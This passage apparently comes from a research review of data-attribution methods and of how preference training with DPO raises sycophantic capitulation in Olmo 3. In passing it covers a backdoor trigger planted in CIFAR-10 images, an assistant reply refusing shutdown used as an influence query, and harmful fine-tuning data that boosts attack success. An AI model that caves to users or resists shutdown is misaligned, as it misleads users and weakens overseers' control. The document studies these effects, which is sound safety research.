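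Even with the right noise model, $b$ would describe how to reconstruct the query gradient from training gradients. If two examples have the same gradient, SuSiE would put both in a credible set because either one is enough for the reconstruction, even though both may have contributed to the trait.

### Using many slightly different models

Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, offer a better source of z-scores. They fine-tune many slightly different versions of a model, each on a random subset of the data and with random changes to the training objective. An example's score is the covariance, across these versions, between the loss on that example and the loss on a test item. They show that this covariance approximates the influence function. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also uses covariances, computed over models close to the trained one,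 in place of the inverse Hessian.

These versions of the model are a real sample and could take the place of people in a genetic study. Each column would contain the losses on one training example, and the outcome would be the trait score. SuSiE's assumption about noise would then be more plausible. Two copies of a training example would also have identical columns, so they would belong to the same credible set.

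However, an example's loss can correlate with the trait even if the example didn't cause it. As versions of a model become more sycophantic, they will probably assign higher probability to flattering replies in general, including replies that none of them trained on. Those replies could enter a credible set even though they didn't cause the trait. Researchers would need to remove the selected examples and retrain to find out which ones contribute to the trait.

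Dagli and colleagues reduce the computation needed by simulating training runs. Their method, STRIDE, learns small adjustments to one model's activations that imitate the effect of training on each subset. Part of its objective penalises simulated effects that aren't additive across examples, so the simulation is likely to hide redundancy. In tests on pretraining data, STRIDE did better than rival methods, but its predictions still correlated only weakly with the results of retraining (0.16 to 0.18).

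### Scoring a whole subset by information loss

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, avoid adding up the scores of single examples. They approximate the trained network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. The information loss of a subset $S$ is the increase in uncertainty about a test output when $S$ is missing:

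$$\text{InfoLoss}(S) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{variance without } S}{\text{variance with all the data}}.$$

In the earlier model with 100 copies and a regulariser of strength 10, the variance is proportional to $1/(k+10)$ when $k$ copies are present. Removing one copy gives an information loss of $\frac{1}{2}\ln(110/109) = 0.0046$. One hundred such scores sum to 0.46, but removing the whole family gives $\frac{1}{2}\ln(110/10) = 1.20$. Scoring the family as a whole therefore includes an effect that the separate scores miss.

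Tailor and colleagues also define information gain, the reduction in uncertainty from training on $S$ alone. The first copy gives a gain of 0.048, and each further copy adds less. A search for the highest gain therefore tends to select only a few copies from each family, which is useful for choosing a small, varied training set. When they selected 500 CIFAR-10 images this way, a classifier trained on them reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for random selection and 23.2% for selection by EK-FAC influence.

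Information loss is better suited to finding everything that has to be removed. Tailor and colleagues tested this by adding a small pattern to 50 images from each CIFAR-10 class and changing their labels, so that the model misclassified new images with the pattern. For each misclassified image, they looked for the 50 training images responsible. Information loss found essentially all of them, while EK-FAC found 6%. But simply comparing the model's internal features for the images found 98.5%, so the test may mainly have measured how well a method finds similar images.

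Information loss doesn't depend on the labels, which is a serious limitation when attributing a trait. Two examples with the same input and opposite labels get the same score, even if one makes the model more sycophantic and the other makes it less so. Researchers would have to combine information loss with a measure that has a sign, such as a trait direction. A subset with a high score also isn't a credible set, because the score measures an amount of information, not the probability that the subset contains a cause.

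## What influence studies of large models show about concentration

The largest influence studies of language models score millions of pretraining texts by their influence on a single response to a single prompt. A small fraction of the texts usually accounts for a large share of the influence, but that fraction can still contain tens of thousands of texts.

### Sparse influence from many sequences

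Grosse and colleagues studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Their queries included simple facts, arithmetic problems and replies from an AI assistant, such as one in which the assistant refuses to be shut down. They scored about 5 million randomly drawn 512-token sequences, then fitted several kinds of curve to the 500 highest scores for each query.

For most queries, a power law was the best fit to the tail of the influence distribution. For three of them, including the shutdown query with an exponent of 2.28, the tail was so heavy that the fitted power law has infinite variance. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query.

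Grosse and colleagues call influence sparse in this sense, but 1% of 5 million sequences is still 50,000. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, with 5.9 trillion tokens, 1% would be about 115 million sequences.

The individual scores were also small. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries plotted. A completion's information in nats is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a sequence with a score of 0.1 accounts for only 0.5% of a 20-nat completion. Grosse and colleagues therefore concluded that many sequences collectively produced the completions. The top sequence can have thousands of times as much influence as a typical one and still account for very little of the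 completion.

The table compares a top-ranked sequence from the smallest model with one from the largest.

| Query | Influence, 810 million parameters | Influence, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.681 | 0.126 |
| Naming a measure of inflation | 0.122 | 0.055 |
| Inventing facts about Canada's prime minister | 2.570 | 0.096 |
| Solving a word problem about hair clips | 0.411 | 0.081 |

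For the small model, the top sequences often just shared words with the completion. For the completion with invented facts, the small model's top sequence was about the band Nickelback, which the completion mentions, while the large model's top sequences were satire and fake news. More texts share a general theme than a particular phrase, so the same response may have more diffuse causes in a larger model.

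### What a partial scan can miss

The researchers found no scores above 1 partly because of how many sequences they scanned. Under a power law with exponent $a$, the largest of $n$ scores grows roughly as $n^{1/(a-1)}$. With the shutdown query's exponent of 2.28, scanning 100 times as many sequences should raise the largest score about 36 times, from 0.1 to 3.6 for example, if the power law continues that far. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed sequences more influential than any they found.

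This weakens the claim about absolute size more than the claim that many sequences contribute. Total influence would grow about 100 times over the same larger scan, so the top sequence's share would fall to roughly a third of what it was.

The percentages may also understate concentration because they leave out negative influence, as Grosse and colleagues suspect. Random errors in the scores can have the same effect by giving small positive scores to texts that have no influence.

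### Reasoning and factual questions

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents against each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical problems. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by the number of nats in the answer.

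They then plotted the top 500 scores for each question against their ranks on log-log axes and fitted a straight line. A steeper slope means influence falls faster with rank, so it is more concentrated at the top.

| Model and outcome | Average slope, reasoning | Average slope, factual |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, correct answers | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| 7 billion, incorrect answers | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| 35 billion, correct answers | −0.36 | −0.32 |
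| 35 billion, incorrect answers | −0.38 | −0.34 |

The top document has about nine times as much influence as the 500th if the slope is −0.36, and about seven times as much if it is −0.32. The formula $a = 1 + 1/|\text{slope}|$ converts these slopes to the scale of the exponents that Grosse and colleagues report, giving about 3.8 and 4.1. These values indicate a much lighter tail than that of the shutdown query.

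Influence was slightly more concentrated for reasoning than for facts in the 35-billion-parameter model. Ruis and colleagues had thought the opposite more likely. They suggest that a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. But the differences are no larger than the reported margins of 0.02 to 0.05, so noise may explain them. The steepest slope, −0.45, was for a question about the slope of a line. The most influential document for that question was a timetable of a lunar eclipse over Kiribati.

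The absolute scores suggest the opposite. Individual documents usually had less influence per nat on reasoning than on factual answers, and the amount varied less from question to question. Both results can be true because the top documents can hold a larger share of a smaller total. So whether reasoning is more or less diffuse than factual recall depends on the measure.

Because the scan covered only a sample of documents, reasoning might still depend on a few rare ones that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the sample contained worked steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, and the documents with those steps didn't rank among the 500 most influential.

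### Do the top-ranked texts contain the property?

Retraining can show whether a model learned from the top documents, but reading them can't. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without certain sentences, and these models also give direct evidence about concentration that doesn't depend on any influence score.

Some grammatical knowledge was concentrated in particular training sentences. The full model, trained on 5.6 billion tokens of text, chose the right sentence in 86% of pairs testing words like "anymore", which normally need a negation. When the model was trained without the sentences that used such words correctly, accuracy fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

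Facts were harder to remove. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its training text supported. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Paris and France, and for less common entities they also removed sentences that mentioned only one. The retrained model lost 261 of the facts, or about 40%. Some of the others may have survived because the filter missed an alternative name or because the model could get them right by giving a common answer. Even so, deleting the text that states a fact often wasn't enough to remove it, although a fact is about as narrow as a behaviour can be.

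The influence methods ranked relevant sentences above others on average, although the top ten for a fact contained few that stated it. The methods weren't necessarily wrong to rank other texts so highly. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) compared TrackStar, a gradient-based influence method, with keyword search. Keyword search was much better at finding texts that state a fact, with a top-ten retrieval score of 0.77 against TrackStar's 0.50. But one training step on a text chosen by TrackStar raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.41% for a text from the keyword search.

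This test favours gradient methods, because a gradient score approximates the effect of one small training step. The test doesn't show which texts a model needed over a whole training run, but it does show that training on a text can teach a model a fact the text doesn't state. Counting the relevant texts near the top of a ranking is therefore an incomplete test of the ranking.

Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that plausibly depend on specific examples. These are easier to study than a broad trait such as sycophancy, which has no equivalent list of sentences to remove.

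### Different methods give different rankings

If a trait has a few strong causes, different attribution methods should tend to find the same ones. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models or shared words. For each model, all 12 methods scored the same 1,000 training documents.

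Across model families and sizes, methods that used different kinds of information produced rankings with little correlation. The comparison involved no retraining, so it can't show which method was right, but it does show that a list of top examples depends on the scoring method.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. Plain gradient similarity predicted a curvature-based method's choices well, even though the average correlation between their rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree about pairs of documents without agreeing about the full ranking.

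A different explanation fits the arithmetic better. Kendall's $\tau$, a standard rank correlation, is determined by the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order:

$$\text{share in the same order} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}.$$

A share of 75% means $\tau$ is 0.5, which isn't negligible. But the predictor learned a separate weight for each test prompt, and the weight could be negative, so a method that put every pair in the wrong order would count as a perfect predictor. High accuracy alongside an average correlation near zero suggests that the two methods agreed on some prompts and gave reversed rankings on others. Using a reversed ranking to filter data and reduce a trait would remove the examples that suppress it.

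### Influence changes during training

Most influence scores describe the model at the end of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that an example's influence can rise, fall and even change sign as a model learns. Their theory considers a model moving from one kind of solution, $U$, to another, $V$. If $\pi$ is the probability of $U$, and $\mu_{i,U}$ is the expected loss on example $i$ under $U$, the transition adds the following term to the covariance between the losses on examples $i$ and $j$:

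$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U} - \mu_{j,V}).$$

The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 halfway through the transition, when the two solutions are equally probable, but only 0.0475 when one has a probability of 95%. Influence can therefore peak in the middle of a transition, especially for examples on which the two solutions behave very differently.

One test used a small network that learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. At first, training on "dog" helped the network with "sparrow", because both are animals. Later it hurt, because the network was learning how mammals differ from birds. Retraining without "dog" produced the same pattern. Leaving out an example for a short period had the largest effect when its estimated influence peaked.

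Language models showed similar changes. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with public training data, the influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern began to grow after about 128 training steps, peaked at around 30,000 and then declined. The influence between opening and closing brackets changed sign.

A ranking from the final checkpoint can miss text that had its main effect earlier. Adding up influence over the whole training run can also hide such text if its positive effect at one stage cancels its negative effect at another. This matters especially for sycophancy, since there is evidence that parts of it develop at different stages.

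### Attention heads that form faster with the right data

A component inside a model may have more concentrated causes than a broad behaviour. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced induction heads to their training data. An induction head is a part of the network that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, the head makes B more likely the next time A appears.

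The study used Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and calculated each sample's influence on how well a head does this. It scored every training sample from the period when the heads form, which avoids the problem of a partial scan within that period. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to 50% of the positive influence. Many of the highest-ranked samples were repetitive XML, LaTeX or strings of meaningless characters.

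Chen and colleagues tested the influence of these samples by retraining the model. When they blocked it from learning from the top-ranked samples, at most 10% of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly. Blocking the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Repeating the top-ranked samples made the heads form sooner.

But the heads eventually reached a similar strength with or without these interventions. They kept strengthening even when a random 95% of the samples were blocked during the formation period. How quickly the heads form depends heavily on a small part of the data, but their existence is closer to a redundant trait, which many different subsets can produce.

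The conclusion can therefore depend on when the models are tested. A researcher who tested these models halfway through the formation period would find that removing 10% of the data had a large effect, but the effect would mostly disappear after longer training. Fine-tuning runs are often short, so a trait might look concentrated only because training stopped before the remaining examples could produce it.

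### Do influence functions work on language models at all?

All estimates of concentration from influence scores assume that the scores measure something real. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In one experiment, the training data combined 20 harmful examples with varying numbers of harmless ones. For each harmful response from the trained model, they checked whether the example with the highest influence score was one of the 20.

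The table shows how often it was for Llama 2, using three influence methods and a simple comparison of the model's internal activations.

| Harmful share of the data | Influence methods | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93–95% | 98% |
| 25% | 29–53% | 98% |
| 8% | 0.1–7% | 98% |

In the last row, the influence methods did worse than chance, since picking an example at random would have been right 8% of the time. Yet the harmful examples as a group were clearly the cause, because attacks on the model succeeded 90% of the time after training on a mixture that included them, but only 0.5% after training on harmless data alone.

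Li and colleagues give three explanations. The first is that the curvature correction does almost nothing. They prove that if the curvature matrix $H$ has low rank, its damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity, which would leave only a comparison of gradients. But the proof works only if the curvature is small compared with the damping. In a direction with curvature $h$, the damped inverse is $1/(h+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 10 when $h = 0$ but about 0.1 when $h = 10$. A low-rank matrix has few directions with high curvature, but training gradients lie largely in those directions, because gradients like them determine the curvature.

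The correction did matter in other experiments. Grosse and colleagues found that, on a model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC matched their target quantity better than plain gradient products did. Sindlinger and colleagues found that plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of their three influence methods. Li and colleagues found little difference between methods with and without the correction, but they didn't test EK-FAC.

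Their second explanation is that fine-tuning doesn't reach a clear minimum, which the original derivation requires. This objection is harder to answer because Grosse and colleagues avoid the problem by redefining the target, but the new target describes only small changes around the trained parameters. They expected it to miss processes such as the formation of complex circuits, though the experiments on induction heads suggest that the scores can still identify which data speed up a circuit's formation.

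Third, Li and colleagues argue that changes in a model's parameters don't track changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This would be a strong objection to a score that measured only distance, but influence on a response also depends on direction. The formula multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the response, so two changes of the same length can have opposite effects on it.

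Most of these tests also assume that the most influential example is the one that looks most relevant. Li and colleagues did train new models on the examples each method selected, and those chosen by activation similarity gave better results on two of three tasks. This retraining measures how useful the selected examples are when a model is trained on them alone, but not how much the original model depended on them.

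Removal experiments are more favourable to influence functions. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading-comprehension tasks, then removed examples and retrained. Removing the most influential examples reduced accuracy significantly more than removing random examples or those chosen by gradient similarity. The filtering experiments on bad career advice also changed misalignment in the direction the scores predicted.

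These results show that influence scores can contain causal information, but not that the distribution of the scores is accurate, which estimates of concentration depend on. A method can rank enough of the right examples near the top to beat random removal and still be wrong about how much each one contributes.

Ruis and colleagues also compared influence scores between their two models, which trained on the same data. When both models answered the same question, the scores had an average correlation of only 0.02. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that larger models rely on different documents than smaller ones. But noisy scores would also produce a low correlation, which is a reason for caution. Distinguishing the two explanations would require training each model more than once.

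### From one completion to a trait

A trait score averages over many prompts, so influence on the trait can be spread across many training texts even when influence on each response is concentrated. Suppose 1% of the training texts account for half of the influence on each of 100 responses. If they are the same texts every time, they also account for half of the influence on the average. If each response has a separate 1%, every text is important for exactly one response, and no small group stands out in the average.

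Ruis and colleagues measured this kind of overlap for mathematical skills. In the smaller model, documents' influence scores for two questions about the slope of a line had an average correlation of 0.32. For two factual questions, it was 0.06. Questions that looked like the slope problems but needed no calculation had a correlation of only 0.05 with the real ones, so shared wording doesn't explain most of the overlap. A trait such as sycophancy might show similar overlap, but none of these studies measured it for a trait.

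The large studies also can't show how fine-tuning data affected a response, because they left that data out. Grosse and colleagues scored only pretraining data, using models smaller than the assistant that wrote many of the responses. They say their results show how a response became part of the model's repertoire before fine-tuning, not why the finished assistant chose it. Ruis and colleagues used responses from fine-tuned models but ignored the fine-tuning data. For example, a novel about a lonely computer might help a model write a plea not to be shut down, while a small set of preference pairs determines whether the assistant ever makes one, and these studies could find only the novel.

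Near-duplicates also distort measures of concentration. In the earlier example with 100 copies of one text and 100 unrelated examples, the copies account for 29% of the summed influence scores but 82% of the combined effect when researchers remove each group as a whole. The scores therefore make the trait look far more diffuse than it is.

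## Sycophancy: where the signal sits in the training data

Blank and colleagues looked for the cause of sycophantic agreement in fine-tuning data, which the large influence studies left out. When a user disputed a correct answer in their test, Olmo 3 7B switched its answer 12% of the time before DPO, 32% after DPO, and 33% after the final reinforcement learning stage.

The rate varied greatly between objections. After SFT, one objection made the model switch 65% of the time, while another never did. DPO raised the first rate to 92% and left the second at zero.

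### Two ways of making preference pairs

Olmo 3's preference data has two main parts of 125,000 pairs each. In the first, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. Nobody compared the responses, so the labels indicate only which model wrote each one. In the second, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 pairs are longer conversations.

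Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage on each of the two main parts alone.

| Preference data | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| None (the SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| Judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| Two-model pairs only | 38.1% |
| All 260,000 pairs | 31.6% |

The paper's main text gives 35% for the two-model pairs, but the other figures here come from the same detailed results as the 38.1%.

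Imitating the chosen responses raises the rate less than contrasting them with the rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT checkpoint on only the chosen responses, the rate rose to 21.3%. Six training objectives other than DPO that also use both responses gave rates between 32% and 45%, so the effect doesn't depend on the details of DPO. Two of those six models, however, often failed to give a readable answer after the objection.

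### Which model wrote the responses

To find out why the two-model pairs had such a large effect, Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and changed the teachers, the models that write the responses. They used nine teachers from three families and trained 15 new students, each on responses from two teachers in the same family. The log ratio of the chosen teacher's rate of sycophantic agreement to the rejected teacher's, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). In the original data, Qwen3-32B is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B.

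There is a reason to expect a ratio. Suppose a pair contains responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, one from each teacher. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the chosen teacher wrote $y_1$ is

$$\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two teachers assign to a response. DPO fits a formula of exactly this form, with its implicit rewards in place of the log-ratios. The reward that best explains the labels is therefore $\ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$, and a student that learned it perfectly would satisfy

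$$\pi_\theta(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Such a student becomes more likely to do whatever the chosen teacher does more often than the rejected one. But the formula only applies to prompts like those in the training data, which almost never include a user disputing a fact. Experiments show that the student also copies the teachers' difference when a user does dispute a fact, but the formula doesn't explain this result.

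When the labels were swapped, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses were chosen and Qwen3-32B's were rejected, the student's rate of sycophantic agreement fell to 0.6%. Training with the original labels had raised it to 35%, nearly triple the rate before training. Both datasets contain the same prompts and responses, so a judge that scored each response separately would find no difference between them.

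### Sycophancy or size?

The teachers also differ in ability, and in two of the three families the larger models tend to be more sycophantic. A student might therefore be learning to write like a more capable model, with capitulation as a side effect. Four of the students help separate these explanations because their larger teacher was the less sycophantic one.

| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Larger teacher chosen | More sycophantic teacher chosen | Student's rate |
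|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | Yes | No | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | No | Yes | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | Yes | No | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | No | Yes | 17.9% |

Teacher size predicts the order of the two Qwen results, and teacher sycophancy predicts the order of the two OLMo results. Over all 16 pairs of teachers, including the original pair, a regression on the log-ratio of their parameter counts gives an $R^2$ of about 0.82. The same calculation with their sycophancy rates gives about 0.77. With so few points, this difference is too small to favor either explanation.

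A cleaner experiment would use two versions of one model as teachers, differing in how readily they give in but not in ability. Blank and colleagues advise developers to choose teachers with similar sycophancy rates, but that may not be enough. Llama 3.2 3B and 1B have similar rates, 26.3% and 24.2%, yet when a student was trained to prefer the 3B model's responses, its sycophancy rate still rose from 12.5% to 21.9%.

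### Provenance as the unit of cause

Under either explanation, the cause is the data's provenance, specifically which model wrote the chosen responses and which wrote the rejected ones. That single decision about which models to use produced an effect spread over 125,000 pairs.

A second set of experiments supports this. The sycophancy rate of Tülu 3 8B, another open Ai2 model, fell slightly during its own DPO stage, from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues kept the prompts from its preference data but had Qwen3-32B write new chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B write new rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the rate to 27.0%.

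Treating provenance as the unit also makes attribution practical, since testing a choice of teachers takes only one or a few training runs. But it doesn't show which features of the responses cause the effect. The two Qwen models probably differ in accuracy, length and style as well as sycophancy, and all of these differences enter the dataset together. They are the kind of correlated candidates a credible set is meant to include, and rewriting the chosen responses could separate them.

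### Searching for the responsible pairs

Blank and colleagues also searched for individual pairs that might explain the rise. Since the test involves a user disputing an earlier answer, they began with the 10,000 longer conversations. A keyword search and an automatic rater narrowed these to 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In those, the user typically asked the model to add or update something, both responses complied, and the chosen one was just better written.

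Claude Sonnet 5 also rated how strongly every response in the dataset endorsed a view expressed by the user, without being told which response was chosen. Only 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones showed agreement. Neither search found anything that appears to teach a model to give in to users.

Next they tried the filtering method that Goodfire's researchers had used successfully on OLMo 2. Removing up to 60,000 of the highest-scoring pairs had little effect on sycophancy.

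A third search used logit-linear selection, which scores each pair by how much an instruction raises a model's probability of giving the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The instruction was to yield to social pressure and change disputed answers. With Olmo 3's normal training settings, a student trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring two-model pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on a random 25,000. Across other settings, the difference was under three percentage points. Removing the top 25,000 pairs didn't reduce sycophancy either. In an older preference dataset, Tülu 2.5, the same method did find pairs that increased sycophancy.

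In the test used to choose the instruction, on a separate set of questions, the instruction to yield to pressure raised the SFT model's switching rate from 22.6% to 38.6%. An instruction to be "extremely sycophantic" and always agree with the user raised it by only 0.8 points. A score built from the word "sycophancy" can therefore miss the behaviour that researchers are measuring.

These failures are weaker evidence of a diffuse trait than they look. Logit-linear selection scored only the first 20 tokens of each response, so it would have missed anything later. Even if the 60,000-pair filter had removed only pairs from the two-model part, 65,000 of those pairs would have remained. A random set of about that size is enough to produce most of the effect, so only an unusually good ranking could have passed the test.

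### How much data the trait needs

Training on random subsets does not depend on how good a score is. Blank and colleagues ran DPO on random samples of the two-model pairs. The last column shows the increase from each sample as a share of the increase from the full 125,000 pairs.

| Pairs used | Share of the two-model pairs | Sycophantic agreement | Share of the full increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8% | 14.3% | 7% |
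| 20,000 | 16% | 17.9% | 21% |
| 50,000 | 40% | 27.3% | 58% |
| 75,000 | 60% | 31.1% | 73% |
| 100,000 | 80% | 33.0% | 80% |
| 125,000 | 100% | 38.1% | 100% |

Training on a random 75,000 preference pairs is enough to match the sycophancy of the released DPO checkpoint, which was trained on 260,000. By that standard the data is redundant, since many different subsets can produce the trait. Blank and colleagues conclude that developers could remove over 70% of the preference data without affecting sycophancy.

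That conclusion needs a qualification, because all 75,000 pairs were two-model pairs, the more potent part of the data. To get the same result by deletion, one would have to remove every judged pair and 50,000 two-model pairs. A random 75,000 pairs from the whole dataset would include only about 36,000 two-model pairs, and Blank and colleagues don't report a run on such a sample.

Randomly deleting 60% of the pairs in the two-model part removed 42% of the increase. This falls between the 60% expected if the pairs' effects simply added up and the 0% expected if the pairs were so redundant that the remaining ones were more than enough. If the endpoint is the main text's figure of 35%, the deletion removed 34% of the increase, which is further from additive.

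Combining the parts gives stronger evidence that their effects don't add up. The judged pairs alone raise the rate by 8.6 points and the two-model pairs alone by 25.6. If these effects were additive, DPO on both would raise the rate by about 34 points, but the full dataset, which also includes the longer conversations, raises it by only 19. Adding the judged pairs and longer conversations therefore lowers the rate from what the two-model pairs produce alone, even though the judged pairs produce some sycophancy by themselves. The formula for the ideal reward suggests that this happens because mixing in responses from many other teachers weakens the average contrast between chosen and rejected responses, and the student learns that contrast instead of accumulating a little sycophancy from each pair.

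Models trained on the small subsets also had much less training, because each run went through its data once. The 10,000-pair run made about 80 updates and the full run nearly 1,000. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy grew with dataset size along nearly the same kind of curve as the model's ability to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. The small subsets may contain all the necessary information, but training ends before the model has learned it. Repeating 10,000 pairs until the number of updates matched would test this. If the sycophancy rate then reached 38%, the examples that teach the trait would be far more redundant than the table suggests.

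None of these runs fully rules out a small set of important prompts, because a random sample would contain a proportional share of them. Google DeepMind's team could produce or prevent date confusion by changing the responses to a small share of prompts, whereas Blank and colleagues always changed the teachers for every prompt. Changing the teachers for only selected groups of prompts would show whether the effect is as evenly spread as the failed searches suggest.

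### Does preference training deserve the blame?

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang and colleagues concluded that preference training adds little to the sycophancy already present after SFT. Looking closely at what the user says resolves much of the conflict with Blank and colleagues.

In Blank and colleagues' main test, the user objects without proposing another answer, whereas in Yang and colleagues' rebuttals the user always names one. Blank and colleagues also ran six extra objections that name another answer, which allows a direct comparison.

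| Test | Olmo 3, SFT | Olmo 3, DPO | Tülu 3, SFT | Tülu 3, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, no answer named | 12.5% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| Blank, wrong answer named | 97.5% | 96.7% | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| Yang, wrong answer named | 60.5% | 63.8% | 50.9% | 45.1% |

Both studies find that DPO changes Olmo 3's behavior very little when the user names a wrong answer, and that Tülu 3's official DPO stage reduces capitulation. The only large increase is in how often Olmo 3 abandons an answer merely because someone says it is wrong.

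The retrained Tülu models suggest that the extra objections do affect the findings of Blank and colleagues, who say otherwise because the ranking of models mostly stayed the same. DPO on the Qwen responses raised Tülu's switching rate from 11.4% to 27.0% when the user named no answer, but lowered it from 71.4% to 59.7% when the user named a wrong one. Similarly, the teacher Qwen3-0.6B almost never switches after a vague objection but switches 59% of the time when given a specific wrong answer, slightly more often than the other teacher, Qwen3-32B. The Olmo student trained on swapped labels also still accepted a named wrong answer 82% of the time. The teachers therefore passed on something narrower than general sycophantic agreement.

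The tests also differ in other ways. Half of the rebuttals in the study by Yang and colleagues are notes that state the wrong answer before the question, so the model has no earlier answer to abandon. DPO raised Olmo 3's rate by 6.6 points on the mathematics questions and lowered it by 4.5 points on the medical questions.

### What the projections miss

Yang and colleagues also use the training data to argue that Olmo 3 was probably most exposed to sycophancy during SFT. The datasets that scored highest on their sycophancy direction were in SFT, and SFT included about 17 times as many examples as DPO, counting repetitions and treating each preference pair as one example.

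The retraining results of Blank and colleagues can be used to check these projections, because both studies used the same Olmo 3 preference data. The chosen responses in the two-model pairs and the judged pairs had similar average projections, 0.069 and 0.061, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Yet training on the first group raised sycophantic agreement about three times as much as training on the second.

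Counting examples is no more reliable, because the original and swapped datasets contain the same text in the same amounts but produce opposite results. Yang and colleagues compare chosen and rejected responses, and find that the chosen ones have higher projections in all three model families. For Olmo 3, the average difference was 0.020 but the median was zero. A small average difference like this is compatible with a diffuse cause, although the comparison doesn't separate the two-model pairs from the judged ones.

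This doesn't rule out the SFT data as a source of sycophancy. The highest-scoring SFT dataset for Olmo 3 consists of school mathematics problems about named people. Its harmless-looking content isn't a good reason to dismiss the score, since ordinary-looking pairs can teach capitulation. Yang and colleagues note that frontier models wrote a sizable share of the SFT responses, and that those models had gone through preference training. Sycophancy that appears at the SFT stage of one model could therefore come from the preference stage of another.

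### When the labels favour agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when people's preference for agreement makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Training with a reward $r$ ideally turns the starting model's probabilities $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)$ into

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)},$$

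where a larger $t$ means that training pursues the reward more strongly. If the starting model agrees with the false belief with probability $p$, the change in that probability is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{t\,r(y)}$ over agreeing responses, $m_0$ is its average over correcting ones, and $Z$ is its average over all responses. Sycophancy increases exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. For weak training, this means agreeing responses get a higher reward on average than correcting ones.

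Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, agreeing responses get a reward of 1, correcting ones get 0, and $t = 1$. Training then raises agreement to 40%. If the starting model agrees only 0.1% of the time, the same reward raises agreement to 0.27%. This kind of preference training amplifies an existing tendency, which fits the evidence that SFT models are already sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. The relevant quantity is the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins, so a simple majority of wins isn't enough. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine tenths of mixed pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest, the average is

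$$0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) \approx -0.09,$$

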